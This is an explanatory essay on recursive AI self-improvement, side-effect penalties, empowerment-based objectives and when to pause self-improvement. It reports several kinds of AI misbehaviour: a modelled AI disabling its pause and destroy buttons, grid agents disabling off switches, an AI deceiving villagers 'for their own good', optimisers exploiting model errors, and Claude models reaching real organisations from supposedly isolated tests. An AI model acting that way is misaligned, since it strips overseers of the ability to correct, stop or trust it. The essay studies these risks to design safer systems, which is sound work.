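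OpenAI's data on pretraining loss show the most striking sign of acceleration. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast.

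This could be the beginning of a feedback loop, but there are more ordinary explanations. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss also leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Two indices of what finished models can do show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis for this mismatch, which is that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

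In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist makes another sceptical argument. On a general index of capability, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credit the second change to AI agents that help with research, but the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to have caused the first. Both companies may have adopted the same new training method at different times.

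These explanations imply different amounts of time to reverse a loss. A backlog of old ideas produces one jump, a new training method may produce a faster but steady pace, and a feedback loop would keep raising the pace. To tell them apart, an assessor has to see whether the rate of improvement keeps rising over several generations of models, which uses up time people may need to respond.

OpenAI's record also gives a rare measurement of how long it takes outsiders to learn of a change. If the change did begin in February, the public found out nine months later, when the company chose to publish. A capability that doubled every three months would have grown eightfold by then, before anyone outside the company had started to discuss what to do. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent, according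 to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The end of 2028 is 25 months from December 2026, barely longer than the response in the example would take.

### Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

An AI that could improve itself might decide not to. Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable AI to help, giving it an exact copy of its own goal. That goal rewards each AI for the clips it makes itself, so the new AI has a reason to take the old one's steel and machines. To be safe, the old AI would have to make its successor share its aims, and it would face much the same difficulties as people who try to do this with AI. Salib argues that rewriting its own code instead of building a separate system mostly wouldn't avoid these difficulties.

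Whether this would stop an AI depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning the improved version with its own goals. An AI that recognises the danger before it can align an improved version has good reason to wait. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely. He therefore predicts that progress will stall for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He also thinks AIs could cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than people can.

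Companies currently decide when to train the next model, and AI agents do the work they are given. Salib's argument dates from May 2024, before agents did much of this work. The agents in Anthropic's article now carry out research on their successors without any reported reluctance. That is only weak evidence against his argument, since today's models may have no lasting goals to protect. But a future model might not try to protect its goals either, and then a successor with different goals would be less of a threat to it.

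By Salib's argument, an AI would also stop holding back once it knew how to make its successors share its goals. If those goals differed from people's, people would most need more time at that point. An assessor can reasonably lower the probability of an explosion somewhat because of Salib's argument, but shouldn't count on it for extra months to respond.

### What keeps its own pace

Some things can't be hurried, however fast AI improves. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't reveal a drug's effects over decades of use, bring forward an election whose date the constitution fixes, or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. It expects bottlenecks like these to set the pace of change for most people, even if AI itself improves as fast as its computers allow.

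A slow process protects an option only if the AI has to go through that process to remove it. If a country requires long trials for new medicines, patients keep that safeguard however quickly AI invents drugs. But a data centre's operator can outbid Rosa for electricity without waiting for an election, and a company can replace its dockers without waiting for friendships to form.

People's responses also go through the slow processes. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's accelerated decade, a parliament elected for four years would see 40 years' worth of new technology before voters could replace it. Some delays remain even in an emergency. During the pandemic, a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in the United States took place almost a month after the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring the regulator to announce such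 meetings at least 15 days ahead.

For each important option, an assessor can therefore list the slow steps an AI would have to complete to remove it, and then the slow steps people would have to complete to get it back. The options in most danger have no slow steps on the first list and several on the second. For example, a person can lose a job to software in a week, while changing the law that allowed it may take an election, a parliamentary session and a court case.

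### When people can't understand the choices

How much time people have also depends on what self-improvement produces. The three levels that Conitzer distinguishes would leave people with very different ways of reversing a loss:

| Level | What the AI might do | What people would need to reverse a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A much stronger digital AI | Hack systems and prove theorems far more easily | Secure software and the ability to disconnect machines |
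| An AI that acts in the physical world and reasons in terms people can follow | Run robot factories, build new ones and send out space probes | Physical control of factories, robots and power supplies |
| An AI whose view of the world people can't grasp | Change the world in ways that people see but can't explain | Some way of telling that they have lost anything |

Anthropic's point about elections and drug trials applies best to the first level. Conitzer says it doesn't seem to apply to the third level, and perhaps not even to the second. An AI with its own robot factories would have fewer reasons to wait for human institutions.

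The levels also affect how quickly people can agree. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group on the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. Some members wanted better cybersecurity first, while others wanted an assurance that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they differed because they were picturing different levels. If specialists in one room can't agree on what they are preparing for, countries will probably need longer to do so.

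At the third level, people could go on making choices and still have no options. Suppose the AI offers the public two plans and faithfully carries out whichever they pick. The plans lead to different futures, but nobody can tell which plan leads to which. The public's empowerment is 1 bit, because their choice decides what happens. But whichever future they want, they have only a 50 percent chance of getting it. With ζ = 2, their human power is −1 bit, the same as if the AI had picked the plan by tossing a coin. If they understood the plans, their human power would be 1 bit.

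Some people doubt that the third level is possible, because they believe that human intelligence can eventually understand anything. If they are right, the problem is again one of time, since an explanation that takes people thirty years to follow is no use for a decision due this week. Conitzer isn't sure that human understanding has no limits. He imagines aliens with a poor feeling for mechanics, who can predict the result of every experiment with moving objects but never think of the wheel. People might likewise be able to check an AI's predictions without ever seeing the options those predictions open up, and so be unable to choose them.

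A more hopeful reply is that people needn't understand everything about a decision to have a say in it. Airline passengers choose where to go without knowing how a jet engine works. An AI at the third level could describe its plans by their effects on things people do understand, such as whether their town will still be there and who will run its school. People could then make real choices about those things, though not about anything the description left out. They would have no independent way to check the description, so these options would last only as long as the AI stayed honest. These options should therefore be listed as ones people have now but would lose if the AI turned against them.

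## Designing AI that keeps people's options open

People who can't check what a capable AI tells them depend on what the AI is trying to achieve. A builder can give the AI an ordinary task and penalize it for closing off possibilities, or give it the goal of increasing people's options. Both approaches require the builder to express "leave people their options" as a number, and most of the problems come from what that number omits.

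### Penalising an AI for closing off possibilities

Nobody can list everything an AI should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, take the example of a robot that has to cross a room as fast as possible, with a vase in its way. Its reward depends only on arriving, so it knocks the vase over. A flat ban on irreversible actions would save the vase, but it would also stop another robot from making an omelette, because nobody can unbreak an egg. They subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

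total reward = task reward − β × deviation

The deviation is how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how much that counts. The AI goes around the vase because the penalty for breaking it outweighs the little time saved. It still breaks eggs to make an omelette because the omelette is worth more than the penalty.

To measure deviation, they define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x. It is 1 if the AI is already in y, falls with every step the AI needs to get there, and is 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average drop across all states:

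deviation = average over all states y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)

An older measure depended only on whether the AI could return to the baseline. Breaking one vase made that impossible, so the penalty reached its maximum and breaking another ninety-nine added nothing. With relative reachability, each additional broken vase increases the penalty because it puts more states out of reach.

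The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Suppose the baseline is the starting state, and a dish of sushi is moving along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The AI takes the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten it. An AI like this might treat every marriage, retirement or emigration as damage to prevent. Suppose instead that the baseline is what would have happened if the AI had never acted, and that its task is to stop a vase from falling off the end of the belt and breaking. The AI takes the vase off, collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because without the AI, it would have broken.

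*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. Krakovna and colleagues later tested a variant of this baseline, and their AI left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe. This method still depends on doing nothing being harmless. If a driverless car does nothing on a winding road, it will crash and spill the passenger's coffee, so the comparison wouldn't penalize the car for spilling the coffee while driving safely.

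Turner and colleagues also replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the builder gives the AI a set of extra reward functions that it doesn't have to pursue. Q₁(s, a) is the most it could still collect under the first of these after taking action a in state s, and Q₁(s, ∅) is the most it could collect after doing nothing. The penalty adds up the differences:

penalty = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, ∅)| + …

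AI's reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

The scale is the total the AI could collect across the extra rewards after doing nothing. Suppose it could collect 10 under each of three extra rewards, and an action would change these amounts to 10, 4 and 12. The penalty is 0 + 6 + 2 = 8 and the scale is 30. With λ = 0.67, the paper's usual setting, the action reduces the AI's reward by 0.67 × 8/30, or about 0.18, so the AI will still act if the task's reward is 1.

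The extra rewards can be random. Five random ones were enough to prevent side effects, probably because damage such as a crate stuck in a corner makes many goals harder to achieve.

The penalty covers gains as well as losses because of the off switch. If the AI does nothing, people may shut it down, and then it can collect nothing. Disabling the switch therefore raises what it can collect, and a penalty for losses alone would let it do so for free. The difference showed up when Turner and colleagues compared the methods in five small grids:

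| What the AI should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Disabling the off switch | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Undoing a rescue after collecting the reward | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to someone | Pass | Pass | Pass |

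They tested relative reachability with the "never acted" baseline and a penalty for losses alone, but expect it would pass all five tests with their own choices of baseline and penalty. The off-switch result also required an AI that planned several steps ahead. A version that compared only the next step failed, because waiting one step would still leave it time to disable the switch. In a simple case with their settings, that version's penalty for disabling the switch at once is 1 point instead of about 250.

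Exact relative reachability is impractical outside toy worlds, because the AI has to work out how hard it is to get from every state to every other. A world with a million states has a trillion such pairs. Attainable utility preservation needs only one estimate for each extra reward. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried it with a single extra reward in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells, and on the way it can wreck green patterns that the points don't cover. The table compares it with an agent trained without the penalty:

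| Task | Damage to green patterns | Points earned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create cells, easy version | 28% as much | More |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% as much | 11% more |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% as much | Fewer |
| Remove cells | About 75% as much | About the same |

A heavier penalty made the agent more cautious, and an even heavier one made it stop moving. Overman and Bayati (2026) have since applied a similar penalty to language models. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, they used it to let weaker overseers restrain a stronger coding agent.

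Even when these penalties work well, they protect the AI's ability to reach outcomes rather than people's. Suppose the system that handles Rosa's housing applications stops reading her form and sends her to the town it rates best. It could still place her in any of the eight towns and could start reading forms again tomorrow, so its reach has hardly changed and the penalty is close to zero. But Rosa's power has fallen from 3 bits to 0. Yang and colleagues make the same criticism of reachability measures in general, because a state can remain reachable even when a person's actions no longer affect whether it comes about.

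Turner and colleagues had the narrower aim of keeping an AI correctable when its builders had specified the task badly. Their method also gives an AI a reason not to take over a power station, since that would greatly increase what it could do. It is therefore better suited to an AI that might seize what people need than to one that advises them. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing every change also discourages the AI from making changes people would welcome.

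### Penalising lost human agency

Mitelut and colleagues want a penalty on what people lose. The AI would earn its usual reward for doing what the user wants, minus something for any loss of the user's agency. With F for their sum over the worthwhile goals open to a person, the objective would look roughly like this:

total reward = reward for serving the user − β × loss of F

An AI with this objective would have a reason to keep reading Rosa's form. But Mitelut and colleagues simulated a hard limit instead of such a penalty, and the two can behave quite differently. An AI with a penalty will still take away a person's goals if the task is worth enough. If it loses 5 points for each goal the person loses and earns 12 for a job, it will sacrifice two goals to get the job done. No reward can outweigh a hard limit, but the limit also applies when a person wants the AI's help in changing their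 life.

The choice of baseline is a problem here too, and it is worst for the slow narrowing that Mitelut and colleagues worry about. If the AI compares each piece of advice with saying nothing, a tiny nudge carries almost no penalty, and the AI may judge it worthwhile 10,000 times in a row. Comparing the person with how they were at the start would capture the total effect of those nudges, but it would also give the AI a reason to resist changes that people make on their own, like Bob's change of heart about farming. A better baseline would be how the person would have turned out without the AI, which nobody can observe. A builder could estimate it by comparing users with similar people who don't use the AI, but only for groups and only after collecting months of data.

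### Rewarding an AI for empowering its user

A builder could instead reward the AI for increasing a person's empowerment, the influence their actions have on the future. The AI then doesn't need to know what the person wants. Empowerment is hard to compute exactly in a large world, so researchers first looked for substitutes, two of which Heitzig and Potham describe. Du and colleagues (2020) used the spread of end states that random behaviour would produce, and Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a system to approximate empowerment from its own summary of each situation.

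These projects mostly used simple grids and video games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. Coding assistants often start well but then keep writing past the point where the programmer wanted something different. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that a programmer who types predictable code has little influence on the result, so the assistant should write that code and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

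They used existing programs as training data. From a random point in each program, a language model estimates how likely the next stretch of text is, and the assistant learns to write the longest stretch that satisfies

−log₂(probability of the stretch) < η

In the simulations, η was 0.32, which means the combined probability must be above about 80 percent. If the next three pieces of code have probabilities of 95, 90 and 95 percent, their combined probability is 81 percent, and the assistant learns to write all three. If the fourth piece has two equally likely options, the combined probability drops to 41 percent, and the assistant leaves that piece to the programmer. No one has to label the data or say what the programmer was trying to do.

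Eighteen people then tried the method without knowing which assistant was which. Each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One had the new training (with a looser threshold, η = 4), and the other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion:

| Result | Trained to empower | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
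| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance, but the differences in preference, acceptance rate and deletions are unlikely to be. In a larger test, another language model played the programmer. Its success rate on hard problems was on average 192 percent higher with assistants that had the new training than with a conventionally trained one.

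The result with human users is encouraging, but it doesn't show that anyone gained options. People may have liked the trained assistant's suggestions because they were about half as long. Preference may also be a poor measure, since Claude users gave potentially disempowering conversations higher ratings than average. *Who's in Charge?* recommends randomised trials and following users over many sessions. For a coding assistant, that could mean testing after six months what programmers can build with it and what they can still build without it.

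Treating predictable actions as unimportant creates a deeper problem, because an AI that takes those actions for people can remove their options. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could work out when a person would predictably do something and do it for them. But someone who predictably renews a lease every year still has the option to leave, and loses it for a year if an agent has already signed. A programmer, by contrast, can reject a suggestion with one keystroke. The method is safest where people can easily undo what the AI does on their behalf.

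### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI that empowers its user has no reason to care about anyone else. In the grids of Yang and colleagues, how often a bystander lost out depended on the assistant's objective as well as on what it could do. They compared an assistant trained to raise the user's empowerment with one that guessed the user's goal and helped with that:

| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses, empowerment objective | Bystander loses, goal-guessing objective |
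| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% of grids | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The goal-guessing assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander might get in the user's way. The assistant with the empowerment objective mostly didn't, probably because its estimates already allowed for a bystander moving at random. The empowerment objective was therefore less harmful, clearly so when the assistant was most capable, but it still reduced the bystander's influence in at least a quarter of the grids.

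Some of the losses came from neglect. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moves the box because the user doesn't need to go there. A penalty based on comparing the AI's behaviour with doing nothing would not apply to this neglect.

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander gained in 52 percent of them, and the change made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result, as one would expect when two people need the same corridor. The sum weights both people equally, but other weights are possible. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each one can do.

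### Maximising human power across a population

Heitzig and Potham designed their objective with these conflicts in mind. Their AI doesn't serve one user. It tries to raise P, the measure that combines everyone's power and gives most weight to the people with the fewest options, over the long term. In the simplest version, long-term power L is

L = −log₂ of the expected value of (2^(−ηP₀) + γ × 2^(−ηP₁) + γ² × 2^(−ηP₂) + …)

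P₀ is P now, P₁ is P one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ makes the distant future count for less, and η sets how strongly the AI avoids bad periods. With η = 1 and no discounting, two years at 3 bits each give L = 2. One year at 6 bits and one at 0 have the same total number of bits but give L of about −0.02. The AI therefore has little reason to take away people's options now in exchange for a much better future.

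The AI also chooses its actions partly at random, so it doesn't always take the one that looks best. The probability of each action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power the AI expects to follow from it. With β = 1, the AI is eight times as likely to pick an action if it expects 3 more bits of power from it than from the alternative. Heitzig and Potham chose this method, which they call soft maximisation, because their measure surely misses some aspects of power, and an AI that always maximised the measure could drive those aspects to extremes.

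They then worked out that such an AI would offer a short list of options to a person who makes mistakes. If Rosa is m times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one, then with ζ = 2 the best number of options is m − 1, so eight towns suit her best when m = 9. The rule is sensible, but it depends on the AI's estimate of m. If the AI wrongly estimated m as 3, it would offer her two towns instead of eight and count this as helping her.

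It would also ask for confirmation. Suppose Rosa tells the AI which of two towns to apply to, and 10 percent of the time she says the wrong one. If her order and her confirmation differ, she starts again. Each order takes one step, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the results are as follows:

| Times she has to give the same order | Chance of ending up with the wrong town | Discounted chance of the right town |
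| --- | --- | --- |
| Once | 10% | 0.891 |
| Twice | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| Three times | 0.1% | 0.958 |

The AI will therefore usually wait to hear the order twice before obeying. Waiting for a third time would prevent a few more mistakes, but the delay would do more harm than those mistakes. The AI does obey in the end, because otherwise Rosa could reach neither town.

The AI can also raise people's power by making binding commitments. Rosa can't safely give up her job if she doesn't know whether an approved place will still be there next month, but she can plan around a binding commitment to hold it for 60 days. In the 2025 version of the objective, the AI models people as expecting the worst action it hasn't ruled out, so ruling out bad actions can only help. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to make the AI give promises, not to describe how people think. It also suits the list of options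 people would keep if the AI turned against them. A promise adds an option to that list if the AI can't break it.

Heitzig and Potham expect several other behaviors that they have not proved. The AI would mostly follow social norms, because people plan on the assumption that others follow them. It would usually split resources equally, unless people's power grew much faster than their resources. It would let someone have a dangerous tool only if it thought they were very unlikely to hurt themselves, and it would be even stricter about tools for hurting others.

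### The destroy button

The most troubling result concerns an AI that can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Heitzig and Potham find that the AI usually leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. This holds for most values of people's power while the AI is running, their power while it isn't, and the share of the time it expects them to pause it. A working button gives people one more choice, worth 1 bit of power, but pausing the AI takes away its help for a while, and destroying it takes away that help for good.

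In their numerical example the AI adds 10 bits, and it tolerates the pause button if p is below about 1 in 11. It may be less tolerant than that. The calculation in their appendix raises power itself to a negative exponent, whereas the formula for L uses 2 to the minus power. With ξ = η = 1 and a patient AI, the formula for L gives a stricter condition:

p < 1 ÷ (2^(y − x) − 1)

The more people rely on an AI, the less it will let them interrupt it. An AI that adds 1 bit always leaves the pause button on. One that adds 3 bits switches the button off if it expects people to pause it more than a seventh of the time, and one that adds 10 bits switches the button off if it expects them to pause it on more than one step in 1,023.

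The AI leaves the destroy button on only if it thinks people are very unlikely to press it, and it switches off the pause button when people want to use it often, which is when they are most likely to have found something wrong. This largely defeats the purpose of keeping people's options open, because being able to pause or destroy the AI protects all their other options. The AI disables these buttons because the model assumes that people always have more power with the AI than without it. Destroying the AI would be a mistake if that were true, but people need the button in case it is false, and the AI is the wrong one to judge that.

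Heitzig and Potham argue that the AI resists only when doing so increases human power, so the behaviour isn't clearly undesirable. That holds only if the AI correctly estimates the effect on human power. A better defence is that a pause can achieve much of what destruction would. If people can keep the AI paused for as long as they like, they can study it, repair it or take it apart. The pause button would then have to be out of the AI's reach, so that the AI could argue against a pause but couldn't prevent one.

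Heitzig and Potham also suggest that the builder make the AI assume a small chance, at every step, of becoming permanently corrupt and working to reduce human power from then on. This would give the AI a reason to leave people a way to destroy it. Assuming that it might break down would discourage it from making people dependent on it. They don't rework the button example with these assumptions, so nobody knows how large the assumed risk would have to be. The builder would have to set that number rather than leave it to the AI, because a corrupt AI would be unlikely to raise it.

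Another variant sets a minimum level for human power. The AI works for its user as usual, but may only take actions that it expects to keep people's long-term power at least as high as if today's level continued for ever. This would make the AI a more useful assistant. It doesn't solve the problem of the buttons, because losing a helpful AI could also reduce people's power below today's level.

### Raising the score without helping people

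An AI with this objective might deceive people for their own good. Suppose a village shares a well during a drought. Each household would save water if it believed the others were saving, but most of them aren't. If the AI told every household that its neighbours had cut back, they would all do so, the well would last the summer, and everybody could reach more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might mislead people about one another in this way, and suggest penalising it for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the AI itself expects. The penalty would cover only beliefs about other people's behaviour. The objective also does little to discourage the AI from talking people out of their goals, since its measure of human power counts goals whether or not anyone still holds them.

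The AI could become much more powerful than people without breaking any rule. If it shares all its research findings but only it can understand some of them, people gain a little power and the AI gains a lot. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether this is a problem as long as human power is also rising. It clearly is a problem when judged by what people would keep if the AI turned against them.

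Errors in the AI's model of the world are harder to guard against, because an AI that searches for high scores will also find the places where its model is too optimistic. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans that would each leave people with 3 bits, but its model wrongly scores one of them at 13. A strict maximiser always chooses that plan. With β = 1, soft maximisation still chooses it about half the time. With β = 0.5 that falls to 3 percent, but the AI would then be just as unlikely to choose a plan that really was 10 bits better. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training, or in the choice of goals and the level of detail, could lead to "wishful thinking", especially about how people behave. They call for independent experts to attack the whole approach before anyone relies on it.

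Most of the evidence for these designs comes from very small worlds:

| Design | What researchers have tested it on |
| --- | --- |
| Relative reachability | Small grids |
| Attainable utility preservation | Small grids and the game SafeLife, with a modified form on language-model agents |
| Agency penalty | Nothing yet, apart from a hard limit in a simulation with four actions |
| Empowering one user | Grids, simple games and code completion, including 18 human programmers |
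| Long-term human power | One simulated person in a grid (2025 version), and mathematics only for the 2026 version |

The code-completion study is closer to everyday use, but it used a small language model on competition problems. Developers could already combine these designs. For example, they could train an assistant to stop at decision points, limit how much new access it may acquire, and have it ask twice before doing anything irreversible. Each of these measures is useful even without a formula that covers all of human power.

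### Whether a design would survive self-redesign

A self-improving AI could change the objective its builders gave it, or build a successor with a different one. There is some reason to think it wouldn't do so on purpose, because an AI whose objective is to support human power would predict that people would have less power if its successor had a different objective. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that reasoning. Even if the reasoning is right, the AI may fail to pass its objective on intact.

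*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) mathematically analyzes an agent that can rewrite its own reward function. The agent has an incentive to preserve that function, but it might replace it with a different, equivalent one. To keep the proof manageable, the paper rules this out by assuming that the agent leaves its reward function unchanged whenever doing so is among its best choices. A real AI may not behave this way. Two objectives can also agree in every situation the AI can now foresee but differ once it becomes more capable. An AI that has only worked in housing could treat "Rosa's applications succeed" and "Rosa gets what she wants" as the same objective, but its successor might also run the hospital, where the two could differ.

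The designs would probably fail in different ways:

- Attainable utility preservation discourages self-improvement to begin with, because a more capable AI could collect more under almost any reward. But an AI could build a separate system to do the job, and if its own abilities stayed the same, the penalty might not register the difference. Counting only losses would remove even the initial obstacle.
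- The coding assistant of Ellis and colleagues has learned to stop at decision points, but it has not necessarily learned to value empowerment. If it trained its own successor, nothing in its training would make it choose the same method.
- The human-power objective depends on a list of goals and a model of the world. A successor with a finer model would have to translate the list, and splitting a town into streets was enough to add a bit to Rosa's score. The successor would also have to keep every promise its predecessor had made, or the options that rest on those promises would disappear.

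None of these projects let an AI redesign itself and then checked how people's options had changed. Researchers could run a small version of that experiment by giving an AI one of these objectives in a grid and letting it train its successor. They would then measure the simulated people's power under each AI, using the original list of goals both times. Neither AI should be able to edit that list.

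## Deciding whether to start, pause or limit self-improvement

Nobody has run even that small experiment yet, so nobody knows whether a self-improving AI would leave people their options. A government or company can let an AI start improving itself anyway, rule this out, or wait to learn more.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting has a value of its own when nobody can undo a decision. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that planners could build later if they waited, but that would permanently destroy public forests once built. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

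Suppose a government has to decide whether to allow an open-ended run of self-improvement that nobody could reverse later. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the run has a 60 percent chance of going well, which is worth +100, and a 40 percent chance of permanently taking away most of people's options, which is worth −120. Waiting a year lowers the gain from 100 to 90 because people go without the benefits for that year.

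| What the government does | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goes ahead now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 | 12 |
| Waits, learns which case holds, and goes ahead only in the good one | 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0 | 54 |
| Waits, learns nothing, and goes ahead | 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 120 | 6 |

If the only alternative were never to start, the government should go ahead, since 12 is more than 0. But waiting a year is worth more than four times as much as starting now if the year reveals the answer, and less than starting now if it reveals nothing.

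Economists call the value of waiting "quasi-option value" and calculate it in two ways. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares waiting and learning with waiting and not learning, which here gives 54 − 6 = 48. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD handbook, compares waiting and learning with the best commitment available today. This gives 54 − 12 = 42, which is lower because it also subtracts the loss from delaying.

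Either way, waiting is better than going ahead only if people use the time to learn. If a year of research has a probability q of settling the question, waiting is worth 6 + 48q, so it beats going ahead if q is above 1/8. If companies only stockpile chips during that year, waiting is worth 6, compared with 12 for going ahead.

The value of a fully informative wait doesn't depend on how bad the bad case is, because the government would learn if it faced that case and wouldn't go ahead. If the loss were −1,200 instead of −120, waiting would still be worth 54, while going ahead now would be worth −420. People who disagree about how terrible a permanent loss of options would be can therefore still agree to wait. Someone confident that self-improvement will go well has less reason to wait. With the original numbers, going ahead at once is better than a fully informative year of waiting only if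 the chance of a good outcome is above about 92 percent.

The case for some development is stronger when development is the only way to get the information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill to find out how much there is. Biologists, however, can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without felling any trees. AI probably involves both kinds of information. Researchers can study today's models during a pause, but Conitzer mentions recent safety failures in leading models that he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated before the models existed.

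Developers could first run one supervised generation of self-improvement on an isolated system and stop before the next, much as an oil company drills a test well before it builds the whole field. Unlike a test well, though, an AI system can act beyond the test site. Claude models reached real organisations from tests that were supposed to have no internet access, so someone other than the people who set up the isolation would need to check it.

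Conditions also keep changing while people wait. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where warming continues while governments wait for better science. During a pause on self-improvement, employers and governments could go on replacing people with the AI they already have. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, adds that delay can mean missing an opportunity. For example, workers who could get a legal claim to AI profits today may have too little power to get one five years from now.

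The original theory covers all-or-nothing decisions, but a government can also allow a little self-improvement. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the argument for caution holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but it fails when people are very unwilling to shift benefits from one period to another. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, the value of waiting mattered considerably less than the ordinary question of what the forests were worth. Much the same is probably true of AI. The result depends mainly on the 40 percent and the −120, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

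### When rivals face the same choice

If one government holds off on self-improvement, a rival may still go ahead. Conitzer models this as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. A player who starts self-improvement gets a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to both players. A player who doesn't start gets no benefit from the other's AI.

In the first version the risks add up, so if both players start, each suffers 2r. In the second they don't, because self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, whoever starts it. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between.

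| Case | Both start | Only one starts | Neither starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks add up, r = 1/4 | 1/2 each | 3/4 for the starter, −1/4 for the other | 0 each |
| Risks add up, r = 3/4 | −1/2 each | 1/4 for the starter, −3/4 for the other | 0 each |
| Risks add up, r = 3/2 | −2 each | −1/2 for the starter, −3/2 for the other | 0 each |
| Risks don't add up, r = 3/2 | −1/2 each | −1/2 for the starter, −3/2 for the other | 0 each |

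When the risks are additive, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. With r = 1/4, both players start and both are better off as a result.

With r = 3/4, each player still gains 1/4 by starting, but they both end up at −1/2 when they could have had 0. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it arises whenever r is between 1/2 and 1. Each player would gain by breaking a promise not to start, so they need an agreement that somebody can enforce.

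With r = 3/2, starting hurts the player who does it, even if the other has already started. So a company that understood its position would stop without waiting for anyone else.

The last row has two stable outcomes, one where both players start and one where neither does. If the other player has started, the danger exists either way, so starting too raises a player's payoff from −3/2 to −1/2. If the other player hasn't started, starting lowers it from 0 to −1/2. This is a Stag Hunt. The players need to coordinate, but an agreement is easier to keep than in the Prisoner's Dilemma because neither player gains by breaking it while the other keeps it. Inspections that prove neither has started would do more good than penalties.

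Conitzer compares this case to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a candle lit by either neighbour will burn down the whole building. Each might light candles because the other does, even though neither would if they lived there alone. He thinks people could drift into this situation if they had always lit tiny candles and one day the shops sold only huge ones. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

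The larger the risk, the less a second start has to add to the damage for refraining to be the best choice even when a rival has started. If a second start adds a fraction a of the first one's damage, refraining is best as long as a × r is above 1. With r = 3/2, the second start has to add at least two thirds as much damage as the first. With r = 10, a tenth is enough. So someone who believes the danger is enormous can't easily justify starting on the grounds that a rival already has, unless a second start would add almost no damage.

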